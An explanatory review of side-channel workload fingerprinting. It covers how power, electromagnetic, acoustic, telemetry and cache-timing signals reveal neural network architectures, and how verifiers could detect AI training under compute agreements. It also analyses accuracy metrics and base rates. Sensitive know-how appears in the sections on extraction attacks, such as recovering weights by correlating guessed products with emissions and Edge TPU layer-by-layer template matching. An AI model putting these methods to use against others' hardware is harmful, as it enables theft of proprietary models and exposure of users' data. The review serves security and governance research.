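# How accurately can neural network workloads be identified from power, electromagnetic and other side-channel data?

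## What can an observer measure while a neural network runs?

Workload fingerprinting means identifying what a computer is running from the signals it produces, without reading the program or its data. These signals, called side channels, include power draw, radiation, sound and timing that unintentionally reveal information about a computation. Neural networks are well suited to fingerprinting because they load the hardware heavily and repeat the same operations. Since about 2018, security researchers have used side channels to work out the design of other people's networks. In 2026, a second line of research began using them to tell whether a chip is training a network or only using one. Any agreement to limit AI training would depend on that distinction.

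### Networks and the chips that run them

A neural network is a calculation done in layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result on. Many layers multiply their input by a large table of numbers called weights. Others apply a simple fixed function or pool neighbouring values. The network's architecture is the number, type, size and order of its layers. Training sets the weights, and two networks with the same architecture can have entirely different weights.

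Most large networks run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with thousands of arithmetic units, or cores, that carry out one operation on many numbers at once. Software runs the network as a series of kernels, small programs that each perform one operation and start only when the previous one has finished. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, recorded the electrical load during this process. The chip idles briefly between kernels and the signal drops sharply, so the boundaries between operations can be seen with the naked eye. The signal depended on the kind of operation and the amount of data but not on the particular values, so their sensor could reveal the network's architecture but not its weights. Increasing the batch size (the number of inputs processed together) strengthened the signal until every core was busy, and after that only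 made it last longer.

Each transistor that switches draws a little charge from the supply, so the current at any instant depends on how much of the chip is active. That depends on whether the arithmetic units have data to work on. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the H200, a data-centre GPU made by NVIDIA, can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second and read at most 4.8 trillion bytes a second from memory, or about 206 operations per byte. A kernel that performs more operations per byte than this is compute-bound, so arithmetic limits its speed and the units stay busy, while a kernel that performs fewer is memory-bound and leaves the units waiting for data much of the time.

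### Training and inference

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the software runs a batch of examples through the layers to make predictions and then computes their error. In the backward pass, it goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for every weight, which shows how to change that weight to reduce the error. Wang, Singh and colleagues explain in *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) that a typical layer needs one matrix multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, one for the gradient of its input and one for the gradient of its weights. Large matrix multiplications dominate both passes and keep the arithmetic units busy. In the paper's power traces, the forward pass appears as a short stretch of high power and the backward pass as a longer, more uneven one.

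Each training step ends with the optimizer update, which changes the weights. The update does little arithmetic but moves a lot of data. *FORGE* (2026) counts sixteen bytes per weight in a standard 16-bit training step, because the weight, its gradient and two running averages are each read from memory once and written back once. For a model with ten billion weights, that is 160 gigabytes, which would take an H200 around 30 milliseconds to move even at full memory speed. Most of the arithmetic units are idle during that time. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the update generally leaves a brief, deep dip in the current an H200 draws. Inference has no optimizer update, and in their recordings the dip distinguished training from inference most clearly. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of training that changes only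 a small set of added weights, leaves a shorter dip.

Training also produces patterns slower than a single step. Training software often runs several forward and backward passes before one update. It also occasionally saves a copy of the weights, and while it does, computation largely stops and power falls to a plateau. When many GPUs train one model together, they must also exchange gradients. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this as a cycle of high-power computing and low-power communication that repeats about once a second across the whole cluster.

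Inference means running a trained network, and for language models it has two phases. The first, prefill, processes all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the prompt in parallel. The chip uses each weight it fetches from memory for every token in the prompt, so a few hundred tokens are enough to exceed the H200's threshold of 206 operations per byte. The second phase, decode, generates the answer one token at a time. For a single user, the chip must fetch all the weights again for each token, and it performs about one useful operation per byte fetched.

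On large GPUs, decode often draws less power than prefill. Ma and colleagues measured between 147 and 292 watts during decode on a card rated for 700, and *AIMeter* (2025) found that peak power on an NVIDIA A800 was nearly 90 watts higher in prefill than in decode. But when Ma and colleagues served many users at once with long answers, decode came close to the full 700 watts. On a laptop GPU and a small embedded one, *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) found that average power was about equal in the two phases, because moving data through memory uses much of the power budget. An observer therefore can't reliably identify the phase from the level of power, and does better with the pattern of power over time.

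Inference can also produce a periodic power pattern, so periodicity alone does not identify training. When Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests running on a server, the requests started and finished nearly together, and power rose and fell regularly as each group replaced the last. Power stayed above the idle level, whereas it drops to that level when a training run saves its weights. The steady stream of requests was also an artificial load. Kimpson and colleagues assume that arrivals and departures in a busy data centre combine into noise with no fixed frequency.

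### The channels and the access each needs

The most direct measurement is the current flowing into the GPU. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) describe the two usual instruments in *Part-time Power Measurements*. A shunt is a small resistor in the supply line, and the voltage across it gives the current. Installing one requires breaking into the line. A clamp is somewhat less accurate but leaves the wiring intact, because it goes around the cable and senses the magnetic field. Gargiulo and Kulp used a clamp-type coil on the auxiliary power cable of one H200 and recorded five-second traces at ten million samples a second. The coil responds only to frequencies above 34 hertz, so the recordings omit the steady power level. Almost all the power in the AI signals lay below 20 kilohertz, so little of the signal required such a high sampling rate.

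A meter on the cable that feeds a building requires no access to the servers. It measures the building's total power draw, after power supplies have smoothed out the fast changes. Kimpson and colleagues assume about ten samples a second at this point, and in their simulations two a second were enough to follow the rhythm of a large training run.

Changing currents also radiate. Maia and colleagues placed a three-dollar sensor within millimetres of the GPU's power cable to pick up the magnetic field of the supply current, so their measurement is both an electromagnetic measurement and a current measurement. Laboratory probes, which cost $1,500 or more, pick up much higher frequencies, from 30 megahertz to 3 gigahertz. Distance weakens the signal but doesn't always remove it. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (2026), Xiao, Feng and colleagues report reading a network's architecture from the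 radiation of a GPU several metres away.

Sound carries some of the same information. Coils and capacitors on the board vibrate as the load changes, partly at frequencies too high for humans to hear, and fluctuations in the power supply add more noise. In *Music to My Ears*, Arefin and Serwadda (2024) recorded these sounds with a miniature microphone near the GPU and a 3D-printed reflector behind it.

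Other channels need a program on the machine but no added sensor. NVIDIA's management software, NVML, provides readings such as power, temperature and memory use, which users can access without administrator rights. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, polled nine such readings once a second. Polling faster helps only up to a point, because the GPU updates its power reading about ten times a second, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025). Yang and colleagues also found that the power sensor on the A100 and H100, two data-centre GPUs, covers only a quarter of the running time. When they ran the same 325-millisecond program four times on an A100, the readings ranged from 80 to 200 watts. A 30-millisecond optimizer update can fall entirely within the time the sensor doesn't cover. However, NVML also provides data that a current probe cannot measure,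 such as how much memory a job occupies.

Performance counters are hardware tallies of events such as memory reads or instructions executed, and they describe the work in far more detail. Reading them kernel by kernel requires a profiler, and Rahman and Tajdari put its overhead at 1,200 to 5,300 per cent, so the job takes 13 to 54 times as long. This is more practical for a thief profiling one short run than for an inspector monitoring a cluster for months. Coarser activity counters add less overhead, and Wang and colleagues read them ten times a second on some of their machines.

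The last channel is delay. Two programs on one chip share its caches, the small fast memories that hold recently used data. A spy program can fill a cache with its own data, wait, and then time how long the data takes to read back. A slow read means the other program has pushed some of that data out. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey of such attacks, describes one that worked between separate GPUs in the same machine and recovered the number of neurons in a network. The spy program needs no special rights, only the access to shared hardware that a cloud customer rents.

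| Channel | Access the observer needs | Samples a second | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current into the GPU | Physical access to the server's power cable | 10 million | Gargiulo and Kulp |
| Power into the building | The supply line outside the machines | 2 to about 10 | Kimpson and colleagues (simulated) |
| Magnetic field of the cable | A sensor within millimetres of it | 47,000 | Maia and colleagues |
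| Sound | A microphone near the GPU | 187,500 | Arefin and Serwadda |
| NVML telemetry | An ordinary account on the machine | 1 | Rahman and Tajdari |
| Activity counters | Monitoring software on the machine | 10 | Wang and colleagues |
| Delays on shared hardware | A program on the same or a linked GPU | Depends on the spy program's own loop | *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* |

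### From a trace to a label

A trace is a recording of one signal over time. It carries no label for the workload that produced it, so researchers record known workloads and label the traces themselves. Gargiulo and Kulp ran 17 language models, each in inference and in three forms of training, along with 25 programs unrelated to AI. They recorded ten separate runs of each of these 93 workloads, which gave 930 labelled traces. They then reduced every trace to 30 numbers, called features, such as the share of the signal in each frequency band, how regularly the signal repeats and the fraction of time it spends in a quiet state. None of the features depends on the signal's absolute strength.

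A learning algorithm finds the combinations of features that separate the labels. Gargiulo and Kulp used random forests, in which hundreds of decision trees each apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, and the results are combined by vote. One forest separates AI from other work, and a second separates training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari also chose a random forest, which labels one stretch of a trace, called a window, at a time. At one reading a second, however, a 30-second window holds only 30 values per signal, and they rely on features such as average power and slow periodicity.

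Recovering a network's architecture requires identifying its sequence of operations. Maia and colleagues trained a neural network to label each sample in a trace with the operation that produced it, using the samples before and after it as context. They took the true labels from the machine-learning software's log of operations, which they aligned with the trace using a burst of heavy computation at the start of each recording. Their training set contained 500 networks with 70,933 operations. Other networks then estimated the dimensions of each layer, and a final calculation adjusted the estimates until each layer's output fitted the next layer's input. This condition helps the attacker considerably, because most wrong guesses do not describe a network that could run.

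A classifier trained on labelled examples can only choose among the labels in its training data, so it gives unfamiliar work whichever label is the closest match. Kimpson and colleagues instead search the power signal for a slowly drifting rhythm, which doesn't require labelled examples of particular models. Other machinery with a similar cycle would also trigger their detector.

### Theft of designs and verification of limits

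The older research comes from computer security and studies how a thief could steal a network's architecture. A good architecture is expensive to find, and companies treat theirs as trade secrets. A copy can save the thief development costs or fees and makes it easier to craft inputs that fool the original. The thief wants the layers, their order and their dimensions. Maia and colleagues assume the thief can send the network inputs of a chosen size and practise beforehand on a GPU of the same make. Arefin and Serwadda point out that even knowing only the family of a network narrows the search. The model's owner has something to hide but, in this scenario, runs the model as usual and takes no steps against the sensor.

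In verification, the observer is a verifier, who checks what a set of machines is doing on behalf of a regulator or the other signatories of an agreement. The operator runs the machines. The verifier has little use for the order of the layers and mainly needs to know whether the machines are training, serving users or doing something unrelated to AI. The operator may have strong reasons to disguise the work and, unlike the unsuspecting owner of a model, decides how the work runs. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a cloud customer, who controls only the programs on a rented GPU, from an operator who owns the hardware and controls all the software on it, possibly including the software that reports the readings.

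Errors also matter more to a verifier than to a thief, who can usually try again. A verifier who misses a training run fails to catch what the agreement was meant to prevent, and one who raises a false alarm accuses someone who complied. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to accept more false alarms in order to catch every run, and a cloud provider to accept more missed runs in order to avoid falsely accusing its customers.

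## What do the reported percentages count?

Researchers in this field usually report accuracy, the share of answers that were right, but what counts as one answer varies between papers. One answer can cover a whole network, one layer, a fraction of a millisecond of signal or half a minute of telemetry.

For example, Xiao and colleagues report 97.6 per cent accuracy for their long-range antenna. This is the average share of time-steps, each a tenth of a millisecond long, that the system assigned to the right type of layer. Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* describes the attack as reconstructing a model's layer structure "with up to 97.6 percent accuracy", but the recovered layer sequences needed about one correction for every seven layers.

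### Five tasks

The simplest task is to pick one network from a list. Each trace gets one answer, so accuracy is a suitable measure, but the length of the list matters. Random guessing is right 50% of the time with two equally common candidates and 1% of the time with a hundred. Xiao and colleagues left most earlier methods out of their comparison because those methods can't identify a network that isn't on their list.

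Recovering an unfamiliar architecture requires naming the layers in order and finding the dimensions of each. *NeurObfuscator* (2021), a paper on defending against architecture theft, describes the dimensions as easier to find once the attacker knows each layer's type and position in the trace.

Accuracy works well as a measure when a layer's dimensions and other settings have only a few likely values, as they often do. Convolutional layers, which slide small tables of weights called kernels across an image, usually have kernels one, three, five or seven values wide. The number of kernels varies much more. *DeepTheft* (Gao, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) estimates that number from the amount of arithmetic in the layer and rounds the result to the nearest power of two. Rounding improves the score when the network's designer also used powers of two, but it would always give the wrong number for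 a layer with 96 kernels.

Weights vary continuously, so the natural way to score a recovered weight is by the size of its error. In *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), the largest error in the recovered weights of a shortened image-recognition network was about 0.000002 in the first layer and 0.05 in the last hidden layer. The errors grow because the attacker uses the weights recovered from earlier layers to calculate the inputs of the next layer. A percentage of weights recovered is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also states how large an error still counts as recovery.

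The last task is to decide whether a chip is being used for training. Rahman and Tajdari do this with 98.21 per cent accuracy. They warn against comparing that figure directly with the 87 to 93 per cent reported for WAVE, a system with a different task, which is to tell families of inference work apart.

### Time-steps, layers and whole networks

An accuracy score calculated per time-step gives the most weight to the slowest layers. Gao and colleagues describe a trace in which one convolutional layer takes up more than half of the samples, while a linear layer takes up only one or two. A classifier could miss every short layer in such a trace and still label most samples correctly.

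The results of Maia and colleagues show the same imbalance. Their classifier labelled 96.8 per cent of samples correctly on one GPU. Three quarters of all the samples came from convolutions, and the classifier labelled 99.6 per cent of these correctly. Average pooling, a brief operation, supplied only 675 of the nearly 600,000 samples. When the classifier labelled a sample as average pooling, it was right 37 per cent of the time.

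Edit distance is a better measure of a recovered sequence. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the predicted sequence into the true one. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) borrowed the measure from speech recognition and divided it by the length of the true sequence. If a network has six layers and the prediction leaves out one, the normalised distance is 1/6, or 0.17. A momentary error in the middle of a long convolution affects very few samples but adds two edits, because it inserts a false layer and splits the convolution in two. Some papers report similarity instead of distance, so 100 per cent means a perfect match. Gao and colleagues' 99.75 per cent is a similarity score.

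Methods that differ little in per-time-step accuracy can differ greatly in how well they recover the sequence of layers. Xiao and colleagues ran Maia and colleagues' method on their own long-range recordings, and it labelled 87.1 per cent of time-steps correctly, about ten points fewer than Xiao and colleagues' method. Its average edit distance was 0.49, or roughly one correction for every two layers, compared with 0.14, or roughly one for every seven, for Xiao and colleagues' method.

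Recovering the whole network is harder still, because every layer must be right. If an attacker identifies each layer correctly with probability 0.98 and the errors are independent, the probability of recovering a whole 50-layer network is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. For 152 layers, the depth of the largest network in several of these studies, it is 5 per cent. To recover nine in ten 50-layer networks perfectly, an attacker would need to get 99.8 per cent of layers right.

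Errors tend to cluster in some networks, which leaves more networks error-free than if errors occurred independently. Maia and colleagues recovered the exact sequence for 40 of 64 test networks, although the average edit distance was 0.118. The other 24 must therefore have averaged about 0.31, or nearly one correction for every three steps. If errors had occurred independently at each step at the average rate, fewer than 1% of 50-step networks would have been recovered exactly. Readers need both the average distance and the number of exact recoveries, because neither can be calculated from the other.

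Maia and colleagues trained their reconstructed networks on a standard set of small images and compared them with the originals. The copy of ResNet-101, a deep image-recognition network, classified 91.9 per cent of test images correctly, against 91.6 per cent for the original. This kind of accuracy measures how useful the copy is, which matters because a thief may not need a perfect one. It only loosely indicates whether the design is the same, since the copy of another network, AlexNet, scored more than three points higher than its original.

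### The majority-class baseline

An accuracy score means little without the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. In Gargiulo and Kulp's dataset, 510 of the 930 traces are of training, so always answering "training" is right 54.8 per cent of the time. Their classifier reached 96.6 per cent on models it had not been trained on, with an error rate about 92 per cent lower than the baseline's. Convolutions make up 75 per cent of Maia and colleagues' samples, so that is the baseline. Their classifier scored slightly higher than Gargiulo and Kulp's, at 96.8 per cent, but its error rate was only about 87 per cent lower than the baseline's.

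Precision and recall measure different kinds of classifier error. For a training detector, recall is the share of training windows that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged windows that are training. The false-positive rate is the share of permitted windows that it flags. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 100 per cent, so neither figure is informative alone. Both also depend on how much evidence the detector needs before it flags a window, so a published pair describes one setting of that threshold.

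The F1 score is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so it is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes. It suits tasks with classes of unequal size because rare classes count as much as common ones. On Gargiulo and Kulp's data, a classifier that always answers "training" gets a macro-F1 of only 0.24, because its F1 is zero for both inference and non-AI work. Their classifier scored 0.955. Maia and colleagues report an F1 of 0.966, but they weight each layer type by its number of samples. With equal weights, their published figures average 0.79.

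### When training is rare

Rahman and Tajdari report a recall of 98.90 per cent, a false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent and a precision of 97.39 per cent. The precision holds only for a test set like theirs, in which somewhat more than half of the windows were training. If the share of training windows is p, then, by the formula in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026),

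precision = (p × recall) / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false-positive rate).

The table applies the published recall and false-positive rate to 10,000 windows with different shares of training.

| Training windows | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 5,341 | 141 | 97% | 98.0% | 46% |
| 10% | 989 | 275 | 78% | 97.1% | 90% |
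| 1% | 99 | 303 | 25% | 97.0% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 306 | 3% | 96.9% | 99.9% |

When 1 per cent of windows contain training, only about a quarter of the flags are correct, although the detector still catches nearly all the training. Accuracy is a poor guide here because it barely changes between the rows. With 1 per cent training, a detector that never flags anything would be two percentage points more accurate than this one. The verifier would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1 per cent for nine in ten flags to be correct with that share of training.

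Computer security has long faced this problem. Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that attacks are so rare among ordinary events that even when intrusion-detection software has a low false-positive rate, most of its alarms are false. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) revisits his argument and finds that most machine-learning detectors still wrongly flag around one harmless event in a hundred, with rare exceptions that flag one in a thousand. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision and recall for rare events, but warns that precision is misleading when the test data contain a larger share of the rare class than the real world does.

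The 1 per cent share is only an illustration. The true share could be close to 100 per cent on a GPU that trains around the clock, or zero at a site that keeps to an agreement, where every flag would be false. Recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on this share, so a verifier can apply them to a new site more safely than precision. But they vary with the mix of work within each class. A false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent could come from occasional errors on every kind of permitted work or from constant errors on a few unusual jobs.

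### From flagged windows to alarms

Rahman and Tajdari's detector starts a new window every 15 seconds, or 5,760 a day. At a false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent, it would wrongly flag about 176 windows a day on a GPU that never trains. An inspectorate monitoring thousands of GPUs could not investigate that many for each one.

There are fewer separate alarms than false flags because false flags come in groups. Each 30-second window shares half its data with the next, so one misleading stretch of signal can trigger both. A job that resembles training will also keep resembling it for as long as it runs, so it can be flagged many times. In the extreme case, all 176 flags would come from a single 44-minute job, and an inspector would have one incident to investigate.

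A verifier can also ignore isolated flags. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), an alarm starts only when three of five consecutive windows are flagged and ends after five unflagged windows in a row. If false flags were independent and occurred at Rahman and Tajdari's rate, a group of five windows would meet the starting condition about once in 3,700 times, or less than twice a day with windows 15 seconds apart. Real training would almost always meet it, since the detector flags nearly 99 per cent of training windows. The rule delays an alarm by at least 30 seconds, which matters little for a training run that lasts weeks. But a permitted job that looks like training throughout would still cause false alarms.

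Kimpson's recordings contain both isolated and grouped errors. His signature check flags any signal unlike recordings of the work the operator declared. In five recordings of decode, it wrongly flagged 5 of 850 windows, each the first window of its recording. The three-of-five rule filters out such isolated flags, and on the test day the check raised no alarms in 28 minutes of decode. On the same day, a classifier trained to recognise training flagged 1.5 per cent of decode windows, and enough of these were close together to raise three alarms. That is 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day if the rate persisted. Twenty-eight minutes is too short to establish either rate, and Kimpson calculates that even the signature check could have a true rate of up to 6.3 alarms an hour.

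Counting alarms can also mislead, because one alarm may last for hours. Kimpson therefore reports both how many alarms start per hour and the share of time spent in alarm. When the GPU ran undeclared non-AI work for 57 minutes, the signature check started only four alarms but was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time.

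## How well have probes identified networks on embedded devices?

Embedded devices are computers built into other products, such as cameras, drones and wearables. Anyone who owns one can open it and hold a probe against the chip, which an outsider can't do with a server in a guarded data centre. Much of the early work on workload fingerprinting therefore used embedded chips, and its reported accuracies are among the highest in the field. All the recordings are of inference, because developers normally train networks on larger machines and only run them on the device.

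### A chip that does one thing at a time

*CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019) reconstructed small neural networks from the electromagnetic radiation of two microcontrollers, the 8-bit ATmega328P and the 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3. A microcontroller is a small, cheap processor that carries out one instruction after another. The attacker sends the network known random inputs and records the radiation, and needs no access to the training data. A first version of the paper, *CSI Neural Network* (2018), covered only multilayer perceptrons, in which every neuron takes the output of every neuron in the previous layer. The 2019 version added convolutional networks.

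To compute one neuron, the chip multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and applies an activation function, which is a fixed nonlinear formula. On a microcontroller, these steps appear one after another in the trace. Each neuron shows up as a run of similar multiplications followed by a stretch with a different shape, which is the activation function. For example, if a program computes one neuron at a time for a network with four inputs, a layer of six neurons and then a layer of three, the trace contains six runs of four multiplications, followed by three runs of six. The number of runs gives the number of neurons, and the change in their length marks the start of the second layer.

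Activation functions differ in how long they take to run. The most common one, ReLU, only replaces negative numbers with zero. Others, such as sigmoid and tanh, need exponentials and divisions, and the program takes different branches through these calculations depending on the input, so their running time varies. An attacker who times the same neuron on many inputs can compare the spread of times with that of each known function.

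An attacker can recover weights statistically because a microcontroller handles so few values at once that each slightly affects the electromagnetic radiation. The attacker guesses a weight, calculates the product it would give for each known input, and checks whether the signal rises and falls with those products. The attacker then takes the best-matching guess as the weight. The number of guesses stays manageable because each weight can be tested separately. Each recovered layer supplies the inputs needed to attack the next. Batina and colleagues add that a wrong guess can still be informative, because it may be numerically close to the true weight.

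Batina and colleagues removed the packaging from their chips before measuring. They argue that the attack would also work on intact chips with better antennas, but did not test this. Their method also recovers less of a convolutional network than of a perceptron. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a later attack against a Google chip, points out that Batina and colleagues' method does not find the size of the kernels or how they move across the image. It also lists their weight recovery on the 32-bit chip as unsuccessful, although Batina and colleagues say they demonstrated all their attacks on both microcontrollers.

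### Reading a small GPU

The Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for running AI in products, has a 128-core GPU. In *On Reverse Engineering Neural Network Implementation on GPU*, Chmielewski and Weissbart (2021) removed its heat sink and placed a probe above the spot on the chip where the signal looked clearest. They ran a small image classifier with two convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers.

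Chmielewski and Weissbart could distinguish a network's layers by eye in their side-channel measurements. Each convolution appeared as a burst of activity followed by a smaller burst for pooling, and each fully connected layer appeared as a single peak. When they added one or two more fully connected layers, the same number of new peaks appeared.

Neurons were harder to count because the GPU computes many of them together. If a layer needs fewer multiplications than the GPU can perform at once, adding a neuron doesn't change the running time. Beyond that point, larger layers take longer. Chmielewski and Weissbart averaged 50 runs for each layer size they tried between 30 and 100 neurons. The time rose roughly linearly with layer size, so an attacker could estimate how large a layer was, but the noise was too great to distinguish layers that differed by one neuron.

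They also timed four activation functions, again over 50 runs, on a layer that produced 4,704 numbers:

| Activation function | Average time (microseconds) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 33.5 | 33–34 |
| Tanh | 36.0 | 34–37 |
| Sigmoid | 43.3 | 41–46 |
| Softmax | 124.5 | 123–127 |

Chmielewski and Weissbart call identifying the activation function trivial. This is true of softmax, but ReLU and tanh can both take 34 microseconds, so a single run may not distinguish them. The times also depend on how many numbers the function processes, so the attacker must find the size of the layer first. The study showed that the traces differ but did not measure how often someone could correctly identify an unlabelled one.

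### Fifteen architectures on the same GPU

In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) tested whether a classifier could identify whole networks from a list of 15 well-known image-recognition architectures, including seven sizes of EfficientNet, four MobileNets and three DenseNets. They made eight copies of each architecture with different random weights. Five copies supplied 15,000 traces for training and validating the classifier, and the other three supplied 900 traces for testing it. The classifier identified the right architecture for 99 per cent of the test traces, compared with 6.7 per cent expected from random guessing.

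The test copies had new weights, so the classifier must have recognised the architectures themselves. But this was a closed-world test, because every architecture in it was also in the training data. Horváth and colleagues assume the attacker knows the device is running one of the 15 architectures, arguing that developers of small devices often use existing, proven designs. They say the attack would fail on any other network unless the attacker first recorded examples of it.

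Running time alone may account for a good deal of the 99 per cent result. The three DenseNets produce very similar patterns, which Horváth and colleagues tell apart by length, and the same is true of the EfficientNets. Running time can sometimes be measured without a probe. In other cases the shape of the signal matters. NASNetMobile takes about as long as EfficientNetB4, but its signal often drops almost to zero. Horváth and colleagues did not test a classifier that used only running time, so it is unclear how much the rest of the signal added. They describe the task as not difficult and the result as unsurprising.

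### Power traces from an accelerator

An accelerator is a chip, or part of one, designed specifically for neural networks. NVIDIA includes one called NVDLA in its Jetson Xavier computers and has published its design. In *AI Attacks AI*, released in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025, Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay attacked the smallest version of NVDLA. They loaded the design onto an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, instead of using a finished NVIDIA chip. The FPGA was on a board made for side-channel research, and the design ran at 50 megahertz. They recorded the power supply to the FPGA's core through an amplifier and two filters.

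This version of NVDLA can process eight kernels at once. Each active kernel adds to the power draw, so the height of the signal indicates how many are running. The chip splits larger numbers into batches of eight, which appear in the signal one after another. For example, a fully connected layer with 500 neurons produced 62 tall peaks, each for eight neurons, and a smaller peak for the remaining four. An observer who knows how the chip divides the work can therefore still count kernels or neurons that run in parallel.

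Other settings change the length of the signal. Larger kernels lengthen it, as does padding, a border of empty pixels around the image. A larger stride, the distance a kernel moves at each step, shortens it because there are fewer positions to calculate.

Gupta and colleagues trained about 42 small networks that differed in these settings and used their traces to train eight classifiers, most of which identified a single setting. They then recorded 100 traces of the first convolutional and pooling layers of LeNet, a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The classifiers identified the kernel size and the number of parallel kernels in every trace, the padding in 99 per cent and the stride in 98 per cent. They also identified the pooling window size and stride in 99 per cent of traces, and distinguished average from maximum pooling in 95 per cent, although the two looked the same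 to the eye. Kurian and colleagues had listed the pooling type among the settings that the 2023 version did not recover.

The scores come from very few distinct cases. All 100 traces came from the same two layers, so each classifier had only one right answer. A score of 100 per cent for kernel size means that the classifier recognised one kernel size 100 times, with different input images. There were also only three kernel sizes and two types of pooling to choose from. Gupta and colleagues expect the method to work on much larger networks because these consist of the same kinds of layer, but LeNet was the only outside network they tested.

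### What the 99.91 per cent measures

Kurian and colleagues attacked the Edge TPU, Google's accelerator for small devices, in a paper that appeared online in December 2024. They wanted to recover networks that were not on any list of known networks. They review 19 earlier attacks on various kinds of hardware, and by their account at least seven either recognised only known networks or assumed that the network's settings were known or fell within a limited range.

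Training a classifier on every possible layer is impractical, because a layer's signal also depends on the layers before it. In one example, the same pooling layer produced very different traces after a convolution with 8 kernels and after one with 32, because the 32-kernel convolution gave it four times as much data to process. If one layer has about 5,000 possible settings, a classifier would need roughly 25 million classes to cover every combination of two layers.

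Kurian and colleagues instead make their comparison recordings during the attack, one layer at a time:

1. They record the radiation while the unknown network processes an input, and cut off the start of the trace, where the device converts the input to 8-bit numbers.
2. They run every candidate for the first layer on the same device and record one trace of each.
3. They slide each of these traces along the recording of the unknown network and calculate the correlation at every position. The highest value identifies the layer's settings and where it begins.
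4. They fix the first layer at those settings, run every candidate for the second layer behind it, and continue until no signal is left to explain.

The published list contains 5,528 candidates per layer. Of these, 5,000 are fully connected layers with 1 to 1,000 neurons and one of five activation functions. Only 432 are ordinary convolutions, partly because the list includes only kernel counts that are powers of two. The standard version of MobileNet V2, one of the test networks, has layers with 24, 96 and 160 kernels, which are not powers of two. Kurian and colleagues say the list can be extended to other values, so the search for such layers presumably covered more candidates than the published list contains.

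The method was tested on 18 networks that Google's Coral project offers for the Edge TPU, each with 28 to 242 layers. Each network's score is 100 per cent minus the normalised edit distance between the recovered and true sequences of settings, and the average score is 99.91 per cent.

Accuracy is therefore measured by individual setting, such as a stride or an activation function. MobileNet V2 has 63 layers with 308 settings, and the attack got one setting wrong, finding 963 neurons in a layer that has 965. Its accuracy was 99.67 per cent by setting, but it would be 98.4 per cent by layer, and the network as a whole would count as wrong. The attack got every setting right for 14 of the 18 networks, or 78 per cent. The other four had one or two wrong settings each, and these errors were small enough that they would hardly matter to someone stealing the network.

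The figure also leaves out some of the connections between layers. In 17 of the 18 networks, some layers combine the outputs of two earlier layers by adding them or placing them side by side. An attacker can tell from the trace that such a layer exists, but not where its second input comes from. Kurian and colleagues found a partial solution for addition, but it requires setting the weights of individual layers in the unknown network to zero. They did not show how an attacker would do this on a real target, and the method doesn't work for outputs placed side by side. In their experiments, they assumed that the attacker guesses these connections correctly. A wrong guess would not prevent the attacker from recovering later layers, but the copied design would still be wrong.

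Each layer took about three hours, including 2 hours and 45 minutes to record the candidates. At that rate, MobileNet V1, with 28 layers, takes three and a half days, and the largest network, with 242 layers, takes a month. A thief who owns the device may accept that delay, but a verifier who had to identify unknown work while it was running could not use the method in this form.

### Weights and input data

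None of the attacks described so far on the Jetson Nano, NVDLA or the Edge TPU recovers weights. *BarraCUDA* (2023), by Horváth and the same co-authors, reports that GPUs in small devices do leak them. A GPU's radiation can therefore carry information about individual values at close range, even though Maia and colleagues found none in the magnetic field of a power cable.

More recently, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues used radiation from the Edge TPU to recover a network's inputs (*Leaking at the Edge*, 2026). They note that such devices often handle medical images and biometric data. If a verifier wanted to use a similar probe, operators could object that it exposes their users' data as well as the type of work.

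### What the experimenters controlled

| Study | Device | Sensor position | Possible answers | Traces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chmielewski and Weissbart | Jetson Nano GPU | Above the chip, heat sink removed | No fixed list for layers; four activation functions | 50 for each layer size; 50 runs for activation functions | Layers counted, neurons estimated, functions distinguished by time |
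| Horváth and colleagues | Jetson Nano GPU | Above the chip | 15 architectures | 15,000 for training and validation, 900 for testing | 99% of traces |
| Gupta and colleagues | NVDLA on an FPGA | Power supply of the FPGA's core | A few values per setting | 100 of LeNet | 95 to 100% per setting |
| Kurian and colleagues | Edge TPU | Above the most active spot, fan and heat sink removed | 5,528 per layer | One per candidate | 99.91% of settings; 14 of 18 networks exact |

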